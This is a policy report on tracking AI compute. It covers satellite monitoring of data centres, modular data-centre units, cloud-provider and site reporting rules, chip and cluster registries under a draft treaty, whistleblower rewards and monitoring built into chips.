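The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined what satellite images could establish at two sites, including a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have counted the site's compute too early. Khazna first said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

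The other site was Colossus, in Memphis. Cooling equipment there implied a capacity of 200–500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. The estimate is accurate enough to show that the site is enormous, but not to determine how many chips it contains. The images were more useful for checking specific claims. The local utility had said that one new substation had a capacity of 150 megawatts, so a second substation of the same size probably had about the same capacity, which the utility later confirmed. Aerial photographs also showed 35 gas turbines at a site where the authorities had offered permits for 15.

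The study is only partly an independent test, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database. According to the study, satellite images are good for following construction at a known address but poor for finding unknown data centres, because even large ones can look like any other industrial building. Smaller ones may occupy part of an existing building and show none of the usual signs. Thermal images might help, since a working data centre gives off heat that an empty one does not. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists left testing them to future researchers.

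A Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia was harder to assess because analysts had fewer documents to work from. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces it from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The analysts judged that a building was in use from the coloured smears that moving fans leave in images, and from water vapour above the cooling towers or cars parked outside. They left out the northern zone because its cooling was too light for AI work. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts of IT power and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents.

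The chip estimate can be roughly reproduced. Racks in the surrounding district are reportedly about 76% full, so the chips and their servers would use about 129 of the 170 megawatts. If all the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C, which draws 700 watts and has about 0.77 times the speed of an H100, there would be about 106,000 of them, or 82,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that every rack was full would raise the estimate to about 108,000 H100-equivalents. Rooftop fans show how much equipment the owner planned to cool, which may be much more than is installed.

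Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's estimate that four buildings, including one that was not yet running, have a capacity of 286 megawatts. The campus's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230. These figures agree well enough to give some confidence in the power estimate. But nobody outside Huawei has published a count of the chips, so the figure of 81,000 chips remains untested.

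### What a database of large sites leaves out

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database therefore probably misses about half of the total, but the missing share could be as little as a fifth or as much as 70%. The interval is wide because the estimate divides the compute at known sites by the world total, and both are uncertain.

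The other half shouldn't be treated as hidden. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, covered 13 sites with about 15% of the world's compute. Coverage had reached 26% by the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, and 44% by September. Even the fastest builders need a year or more to put up a large campus, so many of the added sites must already have existed, or been under construction, when the database began. They were missing because researchers hadn't got to them yet.

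The database is also missing large sites for ordinary reasons. It mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on it. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, do not put permits online.

Commercial researchers see more than the public does. SemiAnalysis, a company that sells research on chips and data centres, also uses satellite images, but only paying customers can see its full results. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the company tracks more than 1,000 sites that use some form of factory-made construction, about ten times as many sites as in Epoch AI's whole database. Some of these sites may have no AI chips, but a government that wanted a longer list of addresses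 could start by buying SemiAnalysis's data.

Small sites are still a gap in the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Its database cannot show how common small sites are, because it researches the sites with the most compute first, although it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. Ownership figures don't show this either, since a company as large as Google can put its chips in a few huge campuses or in dozens of regional buildings.

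Epoch AI's older *GPU clusters* database listed more than 500 clusters and supercomputers but covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. A list of 99 mostly large sites now covers far more. This weakly suggests that a handful of giant sites hold more capacity than hundreds of smaller ones, though the older database also missed many large clusters.

### What a modular data centre contains

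The building industry uses "modular" loosely. Bontigui and colleagues distinguish modular construction from prefabrication, which covers anything made in a factory and delivered ready to install, even a plain concrete wall. A module is a complete enclosed unit, such as a room of electrical equipment. A container is a module the size of a standard shipping container. The largest products combine several modules into a whole data centre.

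SemiAnalysis tracks more than 61 gigawatts of capacity that is modular in this broad sense, and expects it to make up over 30% of all operating capacity by the end of 2028. Most of that will not be in small sites. Amazon and Meta are building some of their largest campuses this way, chiefly because they cannot find enough electricians and pipefitters to do all the work on site. Complete units, which could be used at small, inconspicuous sites, are a much smaller business.

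The best documented of these units is the AI Box, which the South Korean company LG CNS announced in March 2026. Digital Today describes a computer room with servers, chips and cooling equipment beside an electrical room, with generators, batteries and chillers outside. Each unit supplies 1.2 megawatts to its servers and holds up to 576 GPUs. LG CNS says it can install one in about six months, compared with two years for a conventional data centre. It plans a campus of about 50 units on a 27,179-square-metre site in Busan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG CNS Unveils First "AI Box" in Busan*.

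The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum also reported these figures. According to daily.dev's summary of the article, the American company Duos Edge AI offers similar units, also with up to 576 Nvidia GPUs, and has agreed to install 2,304 GPUs for Hydra Host, enough to fill four units. Edge Infrastructure Review values the contract at $176 million. Duos has also installed a small data centre with a school district in rural Texas.

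Other products are smaller. Elice (Ellis in some translations), a Korean company, makes a water-cooled unit with 256 GPUs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ellis Group Builds Eco-Friendly Water-Cooled AI PMDC*. The same newspaper's *Compact Yet Powerful AI Computing Center* reports that Baro AI, another Korean firm, offers cells of up to 400 GPUs meant for ordinary city buildings and research institutes. Built In's *Could Modular Data Centers Solve AI’s Power Crunch?* describes the smallest products, "micro data centers" that fit in an office or a closet. A business could easily own one without its neighbours noticing, but the unit would hold very little compute.

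The newest deployments are small. Money Today's *Building an AI data center takes three years* (2026) reports that Elice is supplying a government-backed pilot in a Busan industrial park. The pilot will have 32 Nvidia H200s for training and 168 Korean chips for inference, shared by nearby factories, and is due to begin trial operation in December 2026. Two Samsung companies plan a modular site in Chuncheon. According to Bontigui and colleagues, the typical buyer of a containerised data centre is a business that needs quick answers from an AI system at one location, not a start-up trying to assemble as much compute as possible. Nvidia, the warehouse owner Prologis and two partners are working on mid-sized sites of 5–20 megawatts.

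### Claims about time and cost

Modular facilities take longer to open than makers' claims suggest. Money Today points out that the promised three or six months covers only the installation of the modules. The owner still needs land, permits, a power supply and a network connection, and the small Busan pilot will take a year in all. Bontigui and colleagues rebuilt the schedule for modular construction from its parts and found a saving of about 36%, or seven to nine months. Testing the finished site takes three to eight months and can't be done at the factory, because the grid connection, generators and batteries are only joined together on site. Vertiv, one of the largest suppliers, needs more than a year to deliver its modular products.

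The cost claims vary even more. Elice's *AI PMDC* advertises savings of up to 70% on construction, and Duos claims about half the cost per megawatt of a larger facility. Bontigui and colleagues found a saving of about 8%. They looked mostly at large projects, so the figures are not directly comparable, but their estimate deserves more weight than the advertised ones because their company has nothing to sell in this market.

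These savings would not reduce the total cost much, because chips cost more than buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to construction. Halving the construction cost would reduce the total by only 16%. By the same estimate, a 1.2-megawatt unit contains about $31 million of computing equipment. Cheap containers are faster to deploy, but they will not make large amounts of AI compute affordable for many new owners.

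### How many units would equal the largest site

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Matching its power with AI Boxes would take:

1,246 / 1.2 ≈ 1,040 units

The number of AI Boxes needed to match Abilene's compute depends on which chips they contain. LG CNS gives only a maximum of 576 GPUs per unit. That would fill exactly eight of Nvidia's standard 72-chip Blackwell racks, and the unit's 1.2 megawatts is more than 576 H100s would need, which suggests that the chips are Blackwells. Abilene supports about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. At the same ratio, an AI Box would provide about 1,480 H100-equivalents, or 2.6 per chip.

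| What the units hold | H100-equivalents per unit | Units needed to match Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 576 H100s | 576 | 2,560 |
| 576 chips, with Abilene's ratio of compute to power | 1,480 | 1,000 |

Replacing the largest site with scattered units would thus require at least 1,000 of them, each with its own power supply. At the density planned for Busan, 1,040 units placed together would cover about 0.57 square kilometres. The computing equipment would cost about $32 billion whether or not the units were scattered.

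With all 50 units, the planned Busan campus would have about 74,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the 20.2 million probably operating worldwide in March 2026. The four Duos units would add about 0.03%. It would take about 1,360 container-sized units to hold a tenth of the world's stock. Far fewer have been announced, so complete modular units almost certainly hold less than 1% of the world's AI compute today. If small sites hold a large share, most of it must be in ordinary server rooms and rented halls.

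A single unit can still exceed the limit in rules that set a low one. With the newer chips in the table, it would be at almost twice the limit in the US rule on remote access, while 576 H100s would fall below that limit. In 90 days of training, the unit with newer chips would deliver roughly 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.6 times as much as 576 H100s.

### Whether modular means hard to track

When an owner puts many units together, they are about as easy to see as any other data centre. Epoch AI's database already includes sites below 50 megawatts, and the Busan campus would have 60 megawatts of IT power on a plot the size of four football pitches. Its chillers and generators would stand in the open. Such outdoor equipment might make a container campus easier to assess than one of Amazon's standard buildings.

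Fast construction does not hide a site either. Meta has been putting chips in fabric-covered halls of about 11,600 square metres each in New Albany, Ohio. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* tracked the project using documents and satellite images, and SemiAnalysis counted eight halls by April 2026, nine months after Meta announced them. But fast construction makes surveys go out of date sooner, because if a site can appear in six months, a researcher who checks an area once a year may miss it until it has been running for some time.

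Scattered units are harder to identify. One AI Box needs a few chillers and a generator, as does a hospital or a small factory. It may not need its own substation, which is one of the three features analysts look for. An image might show only a container behind a warehouse, which could hold AI chips, ordinary servers or electrical equipment. Even if an analyst identified one unit correctly, finding a thousand would take a thousand separate leads, each leading to at most 0.1% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

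Permits are also less useful for finding small units. A data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, but a permit for one or two generators looks like thousands of others. Duos can also supply its own power. Data Center Frontier's *Duos Pairs Mobile Power and Modular Edge Data Centers* describes a fleet of 30 mobile gas turbines, totalling 850 megawatts, that lets the company start a site without waiting for a grid connection. A unit powered this way would not appear in the utility's list of new customers. Turbines are easy to spot, however, as the photographs from Memphis showed, and an average one in this fleet could power more than 20 AI Boxes.

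Owners can also move units. A container 96 inches wide fits within American federal limits for ordinary lorries, so it can cross state lines without a special permit if it is light enough. Larger modules leave more of a record, because loads wider than about 16 feet need an engineering review of the bridges on the route, which can take 7 to 21 days in each state, according to Bontigui and colleagues. The chips may travel separately from the unit, because insurers often refuse to cover more than one or two racks of expensive AI equipment on a single lorry.

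Moving a site would therefore be slow and expensive, but possible, and a database built from satellite images could show the old address for months. Resale is even harder to detect, because the container stays in place and keeps running when the chips inside change owners.

Other people can see these small sites. The manufacturer tests each unit in its factory, and someone has to connect and test it at its destination. The grid operator, if there is one, knows how much power the site uses, and the chip supplier knows who placed the original order. A government could ask them, or require energy reports from sites as small as a single unit. It would have more manufacturers than chip designers to question. SemiAnalysis counts over 80 companies in the market for modular equipment, though most make only power or cooling equipment.

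The worry that modular data centres will escape detection is justified for single units, which satellites cannot reliably find, but mostly mistaken for groups of units. Modular data centres currently hold a very small share of the world's chips. A company that wanted to hide a few thousand GPUs could do so without a container by renting space in an existing building, where there would be nothing new to photograph.

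### A survey that would measure the share

A random sample could show how much compute is in small sites, and the simplest method would be to sample chips instead of places. Adding smaller sites to a database that starts with the largest will never show this, because the researchers cannot tell what they have missed.

A government could require the chip designers, or the companies that assemble servers, to list every AI server they have shipped since 2022. Statisticians would draw 1,000 servers at random, with each server's chance of selection proportional to its compute. Investigators would trace each one from its first buyer to its present location, inspect some in person to check the findings, and record the site's IT power in bands: below 5 megawatts, 5–20, 20–100 and above 100.

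If 150 of the 1,000 servers were at sites below 100 megawatts, those sites would hold about 15% of the compute, give or take about 2 percentage points. The margin would be at most about 3 points whatever the result. Even a sample of 300 servers would give a margin of less than 6 points, far narrower than the range in Epoch AI's coverage figure.

Some servers would be impossible to trace because they had been scrapped, resold or smuggled. The survey should report these separately instead of leaving them out. If investigators found 15% of the sampled servers at small sites and could not locate another 10%, the true share at small sites would be between 15% and 25%, apart from sampling error. The untraced share would also be the first direct measure of how much compute nobody can find, which differs from how much is missing from public databases.

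The sample would miss Chinese chips unless Huawei and other Chinese designers took part. It would also depend on the owners' cooperation, so a second survey should sample by location. Researchers could choose a few dozen electricity districts at random, obtain a list of every customer drawing more than 500 kilowatts, and find out which ran AI chips. This would include servers that could no longer be traced through sales records, but not those powered by mobile turbines.

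A private group could try a smaller version without any new legal powers. Epoch AI, which already covers 15 sites in Texas, could pick a few counties there at random and search them for every AI data centre, however small, using generator permits, property listings, thermal images and visits. If it found little that was not already in its database, the missing half of the world's compute would more likely be in large sites that nobody has yet surveyed.

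## The case for reporting by chip owners, cloud providers and site operators

Satellites cannot reliably find a single container of AI chips, but whoever bought the chips, pays for their electricity or bills customers for renting them knows what is inside. Requiring these people to report what they know is the obvious way to fill the gaps in public databases. A few governments have tried this, mostly for energy policy or export control. But few of their rules would cover a unit of 576 chips, and no single rule would give a regulator the number, location, ownership and use of the chips.

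### What a cloud provider's records show

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Banks already play a similar role in fighting money laundering by checking customers' identities, keeping records and reporting suspicious transfers. Cloud providers would have far fewer customers to check than banks, because hardly anyone rents enough chips to train a leading model.

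Providers already hold most of the necessary records. To bill a customer, they must know who is paying, what hardware the customer has and for how many hours. To keep their machines running, they also measure power use, traffic between servers and, in some cases, how hard each chip is working. They normally cannot look at the customer's code or data, but Heim and colleagues think the other records are enough to estimate how much compute a customer has used and, less reliably, what kind of work it was.

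The amount is easy to limit from above, because the calculation needs only the bill, which a customer can hardly falsify. Suppose a customer rents 576 H100s for 90 days. Even if every chip ran at its full 8-bit speed without a pause, the total could not exceed:

576 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 7,776,000 ≈ 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If a customer's bill covers too little computing to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the cloud provider can be sure that the customer did not reach it on the rented chips, without knowing anything else about the job. The bill is less informative about bigger customers, because one who rented enough to pass the threshold may have trained several small models instead, or just run a chatbot.

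To tell these apart, a provider has to look at how the chips behave. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically work at a steady rate, exchange data in a regular pattern and send little to the outside world. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services. Other researchers trained software on records of more than 3,000 jobs to tell ten types of AI model apart, which it did with 95% accuracy.

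That result may not carry over to real customers, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5% is also a problem when reportable jobs are rare. If a provider screened 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were reportable, it would get about 50 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers should declare what they are doing and that providers should use the software to check the declarations and follow up doubtful cases. Checking declarations is a more realistic use of the software than automatically reporting customers to the government.

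A customer could disguise a training run, for example by using unusual number formats or leaving chips partly idle, but this would waste expensive computing time. A provider who expects training runs to have little outside traffic might also misclassify a distributed run that nobody is disguising, because a site that uses DiLoCo sends its updates to other sites over outside connections.

A more serious limitation is that the scheme needs providers to be independent of developers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, had 48% of the compute available to the five leading developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had the other 52%, so Google, for instance, would be checking itself. Even providers that serve outside developers may have a stake in them, as Amazon does in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such companies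 have strong reasons to collude on false reports, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for them.

### Customers who spread their work around

Each provider sees only the work that customers do on its own machines. A developer who wanted to stay below a reporting threshold could train with one provider, save the model and continue with another. A run on 20,000 H100s for 90 days uses about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer changed providers halfway through, each would record only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below a threshold of 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A job on 20,000 chips has the same high rate whether it runs for 45 days or 90.

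The rate helps less if the developer uses both providers at once, with 10,000 chips at each. Someone then has to combine their records. Providers don't want to tell their competitors about their customers, and doing so might break competition law. Heim and colleagues propose a technical system for exchanging this information without exposing confidential details, but they do not design one. It would be simpler for a regulator to collect the reports and add them up, if every provider identified customers the same way.

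That is difficult because a developer can rent through several companies with different names. Banks carry out "enhanced due diligence" on their riskiest clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on who ultimately controls a company. Doing this for every cloud customer would be too expensive, but not for the few who rent thousands of chips.

### Reporting rules so far

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained a rule about clusters as well as its better-known rule about models. Anyone who owned or was developing a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second, had to tell the government its location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final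 rule.

About 50,500 H100s can perform 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits. A unit of 576 H100s has 1.1% of that capacity, and a unit with newer chips has about 3%. An operator would have had nothing to report until it linked 35 of the newer units. The rule would therefore have produced reliable figures for the sites that satellite analysts find most easily, but none for small ones.

In January 2024, the department had also proposed customer checks. US cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, even one who rented a single chip, and report any who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This proposal was not final either when the order ended. Hardly any customers would have triggered the training report with one modular unit. At 8 bits and 40% utilisation, a unit would take about 2.7 years to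 reach 10²⁶ operations with newer chips and about seven years with H100s.

Neither duty applied to American customers. Heim and colleagues would also check American customers, but only those who use compute on the scale of the leading developers. They note that critics of the broader proposal, including a telecommunications committee that advises the US government, thought it would raise privacy problems and drive business to foreign providers but do little to stop hackers.

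The European Union's rule is less ambitious but covers much smaller sites. Since 2024, owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power have had to report on their energy performance, including installed power, energy consumption, data traffic and the use of waste heat. A modular unit with 1.2 megawatts is well above the threshold. The units that Duos is supplying to Hydra Host would also be above it if they were in Europe. Edge Infrastructure Review's *Duos lands $176M GPUaaS deal as AI demand pushes compute beyond hyperscale* gives the site's power as 4.3 megawatts, or about 1.1 for each of the four units. At the AI Box's power per chip, an operator would have to install fewer than 240 chips to avoid reporting.

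The EU wanted these reports for energy policy, so operators do not have to state how many AI chips a site contains. A 500-kilowatt hall could hold about 620 H100-equivalents, at the ratio found in Abilene, or a bank's ordinary servers. If the EU also asked for the number of AI chips of each model and the name of their owner, it would know how many chips there were at nearly every site that matters and who owned them. Operators already fill in the form, so this would add very little work.

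### When the chips and their user are in different countries

If a Singaporean company bought AI chips, installed them in Malaysia and rented them to a developer in Shanghai, a Malaysian register of chips could be accurate without showing that a Chinese company was training a model on them. Customs officers and satellite analysts would not detect the rental either, because the chips would stay in Malaysia. Only the provider's customer records would link the chips to the developer.

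The US remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, addresses this by controlling chip sales. It requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that would give Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the Commerce Department announced the restriction two days before it took effect, and that it affects shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies have rented compute to train models. Nvidia warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business".

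A licence requirement gives the department the most control before the chips leave the exporter, and much less over a data centre that already has its chips and later takes on a Chinese customer. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department authority to regulate the renting itself. In early December 2026 it was still a bill, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

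Both measures depend on someone knowing who the customer really is. A Chinese developer could rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, and the exporter might have no reason to know about it. The rule would work better if cloud providers also had to carry out the customer checks that the department proposed in 2024.

The table compares the American and European rules, using one unit with either 576 H100s or 576 newer chips.

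| Rule | Trigger | Would it catch one unit? | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reports (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁰ operations per second | No: 1–3% of the trigger | Capacity, location and owner |
| US identity checks (proposed in 2024) | Any foreign customer | Only if a US provider rents it to a foreigner | Who is using it |
| US training reports (proposed in 2024) | Foreign customer trains with 10²⁶ operations | Very unlikely: about 3–7 years of computing | Who is using it, and what for |
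| EU energy reports (since 2024) | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Yes | Location, operator and power |
| US remote-access rule (since November 2026) | Chinese companies' access to about 760 H100s | With newer chips, yes; with H100s, no | Who will use it |

### A register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents

Some researchers want governments to record far more than this. One proposal is a chip registry, in which sellers report each sale and transfer of an advanced chip. Heim and colleagues suggest using one to check what cloud providers declare. A registry could show that the chips in a container had a new owner, even if the container never moved. Another proposal is a cluster registry, in which each owner reports what is at each site.

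Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that relies mainly on registering clusters. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, and governments would register every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to enforce the ban. A unit of 576 H100s is 36 times that threshold, and one with newer chips is about 92 times.

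Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At half their full 8-bit speed, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level above which a training run would need approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore easily break the lower limit but would have to run the chips for years to break the upper one. Chips at different sites would count as one cluster if they worked on the same job, so an owner could not lawfully avoid registration by spreading them out.

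Each government would have 120 days to list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster, how they were connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not write off working chips as scrap.

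The treaty also goes beyond record-keeping. Large data centres could stay where they were, under supervision. But owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to larger monitored sites and use them remotely, which would eliminate small independent modular data centres.

Scher and colleagues would start with the biggest clusters. They expect governments to find those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, those above 100 within 100 days and the rest within two years. They also judged how useful each method would be to a government looking for clusters on its own territory:

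| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports by owners | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales and supply records | Very | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Somewhat | No | No |
| Monitoring of power use | Somewhat | No | No | No |
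| Watching the black market | No | Somewhat | Very | Very |

These opinions are untested, since nobody has ever tried to round up a country's AI chips, but they agree with the other evidence on satellite images. A 576-chip unit is small enough that images are not much use and a government has to rely on paperwork and people. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy it would be to find clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect that it may get quite difficult below 100.

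Even a complete register would soon become inadequate if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years. At the 20-fold yearly fall Scher estimated separately, it would take 11 months. The treaty would therefore also ban much AI research, though such a ban is far harder to enforce than a register. Without it, registering small clusters would only delay the spread of a given ability.

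### Inspectors and paid informants

Owners who break the rules are unlikely to register, so someone has to check. Under the draft treaty, a country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours of the decision to send them. But the treaty's governing council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. This looks like a serious flaw in a treaty meant for two countries that don't trust each other, though each would also keep using its own intelligence services.

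The treaty would also allow at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. If a government spread as much compute as the largest known site has across 1,000 modular units, inspectors would need to know where the units were and would take 50 years to visit them all.

The people who build and run data centres are the most likely to report a secret one. Even a secret data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers. Scher and colleagues would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped such people from reporting a violation, and would offer them and their families asylum. They consider whistleblowers more useful for exposing a government's secret project than for finding private owners, because a government has many other ways to investigate its own citizens.

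The United States may soon pay for this kind of information. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would allow people whose information led to a fine for breaking export controls to receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Foreigners would be eligible. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to investigate if it was. An employee who lost a job for reporting could sue to get it back with double back pay. Compliance staff and auditors could claim a reward for what they learned at work only if they had told their superiors at least 120 days earlier or another exception applied.

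The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. Senator Mark Warner's office announced the passage in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*.

A reward of this size could be very attractive, since the informant in a case with a $20 million fine would get at least $2 million. But the reward comes out of money the government has collected, so there may be nothing to share if the smuggler is a foreign shell company with no American assets. The bill also covers only breaches of export controls. An American company with an unreported cluster in Ohio is breaking no export rule, so an employee who reported it would get nothing. A whistleblower programme can help enforce a register only once the law requires owners to register.

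### Registering chips before they disperse

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should start tracking chips now, even if they have no plans to restrict AI. (Barnett also helped write the draft treaty, so both arguments come from the same group.) Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres. As chips spread to more buyers and countries, some through smugglers who leave no records, finding them all may become practically impossible. A government that refuses to cooperate now might change its mind later, but any chips it had lost track of by then would be hard to find.

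Barnett worries about the absolute number of missing chips rather than their share of the total. If a register missed just 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in operation in March 2026, 200,000 would be unrecorded. Working together at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week.

Recording sales of new chips is a good first step, but it would miss the chips already in use, some of which will still be powerful enough to matter. If the world's stock keeps doubling every nine months, chips that do not yet exist will make up about 84% of it in two years. Sales are also the easiest to record because there are so few chip designers.

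Nobody knows how much dispersal would be too much, as Barnett admits. It is also unclear how fast chips are dispersing. Complete modular units hold less than 1% of the world's AI compute, and the leading developers' share may be rising. There is still a good case for starting early, because the number of chips outside large sites can grow even while their share falls, and a register is much cheaper to set up while most chips have had only one owner.

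Barnett also recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent from cloud providers instead. This would keep the chips in places that are easy to monitor. It would also rule out many of the uses companies now sell modular units for, such as a shared machine for a group of factories.

### Cost, privacy and concentrated power

The burden on owners depends on what the law requires. The owner of a modular unit has a list of its equipment for the insurers. Sending that list to a government every quarter would cost very little, whereas moving the chips to another site would cost a great deal. Cost objections to the draft treaty are therefore reasonable, but most of them don't apply to a simple register.

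Privacy is a smaller problem for owners than for cloud customers. Heim and colleagues note that Europe's data protection law mainly protects individuals, whereas the relevant customers are large companies. Reporting across borders is more difficult. European judges have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and an American rule requiring providers to report on their European customers could meet the same resistance. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the customer's own government, if that country is a close ally, and that the two governments could then share some of the information.

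Customers may also worry about what a government would do with the reports. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services on request, and in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts under a surveillance law. Some customers would move to countries with fewer rules, and some countries might keep their rules weak to attract them. Regulators therefore have a reason to collect as little as possible, and while they need to know how many chips a customer rents, they rarely need to know what is on them.

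The concern about concentration of power is harder to answer. Heim and colleagues accept that the cost of complying could keep small providers out of the market, and Barnett's limits on sales would keep them out by design. A start-up that could not buy its own chips would probably have to rent them from one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. That company might be developing a competing model and would know how much compute the start-up was using.

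Governments would gain power as well. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian rulers could abuse a system that gathers chips into a few places, supervises training and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controls the first superintelligent system, perhaps one to ten people, could have unrivalled power over everyone else. Anyone who finds that outcome likely may accept the risk of a very intrusive treaty. That reasoning does not justify intrusive rules for enforcing export controls or planning the electricity supply, since a register that leaves the chips where they are would be enough for both.

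### Governments that refuse

A country can decline to take part, or take part and hide some of its chips. Barnett thinks a few uncooperative states could be managed through diplomatic and economic pressure or the threat of force, provided they had few chips. Military data centres are a problem even in countries that cooperate, because armies do not want foreign inspectors inside them. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand.

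Heim and colleagues suggest making access to the best chips conditional on proper oversight, much as banks must follow anti-money-laundering rules to do business in the United States. Scher and colleagues would similarly refuse chips to any country outside their treaty. The threat is credible for most of the world because few companies make the leading chips. It is much weaker against China, which makes some of its own chips. Using the threat too freely would also encourage other countries to develop alternatives.

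Inspectors can check a country's chip register against the records of the companies that sold the chips, so they don't have to rely entirely on the government's honesty. If designers have shipped 100,000 chips to a country and chip owners there have registered or scrapped only 90,000, inspectors know that 10,000 are missing, though not where they are. Chips that a country makes for itself leave no foreign sales record, so this check would work for them only if outsiders could count them as they left the factory.

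## The case for monitoring built into AI chips

A register can show that a company owns 20,000 AI chips but not how the chips were used last month, and a visiting inspector may learn little more. Some researchers therefore propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that report on or limit its use.

If every chip kept a trustworthy count of its own operations, the size of the data centre would matter much less for tracking computing power. A developer who trained a model on 1,000 scattered modular units would have to account for as many operations as one who used a single campus. Splitting the training run between cloud providers would not reduce the total either, because the count would come from the chips.

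Built-in monitoring works only if nearly all the chips in service have it. As with an incomplete register, even a small share of unmetered chips would be enough for a large training run. Rahman points out that the authorities would notice if many equipped chips stopped reporting. They would get no such warning about chips that never had the feature.

### Counting operations on the chip

Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters that record its operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other chips. Samar Ansari's review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND proposal to adapt these counters and add circuits that set a maximum. This would be the cheapest way to meter a chip, but the counters are meant for debugging. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the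 host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counts, and that the H100 keeps no sealed log.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a more ambitious design called the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG. A small separate computer, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, with both inside a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor could check the data and instructions going in and out against a rule. Its designers would publish its plans so that any government could look for hidden functions. They could do this without revealing trade secrets, because the processor is much simpler than the AI chip.

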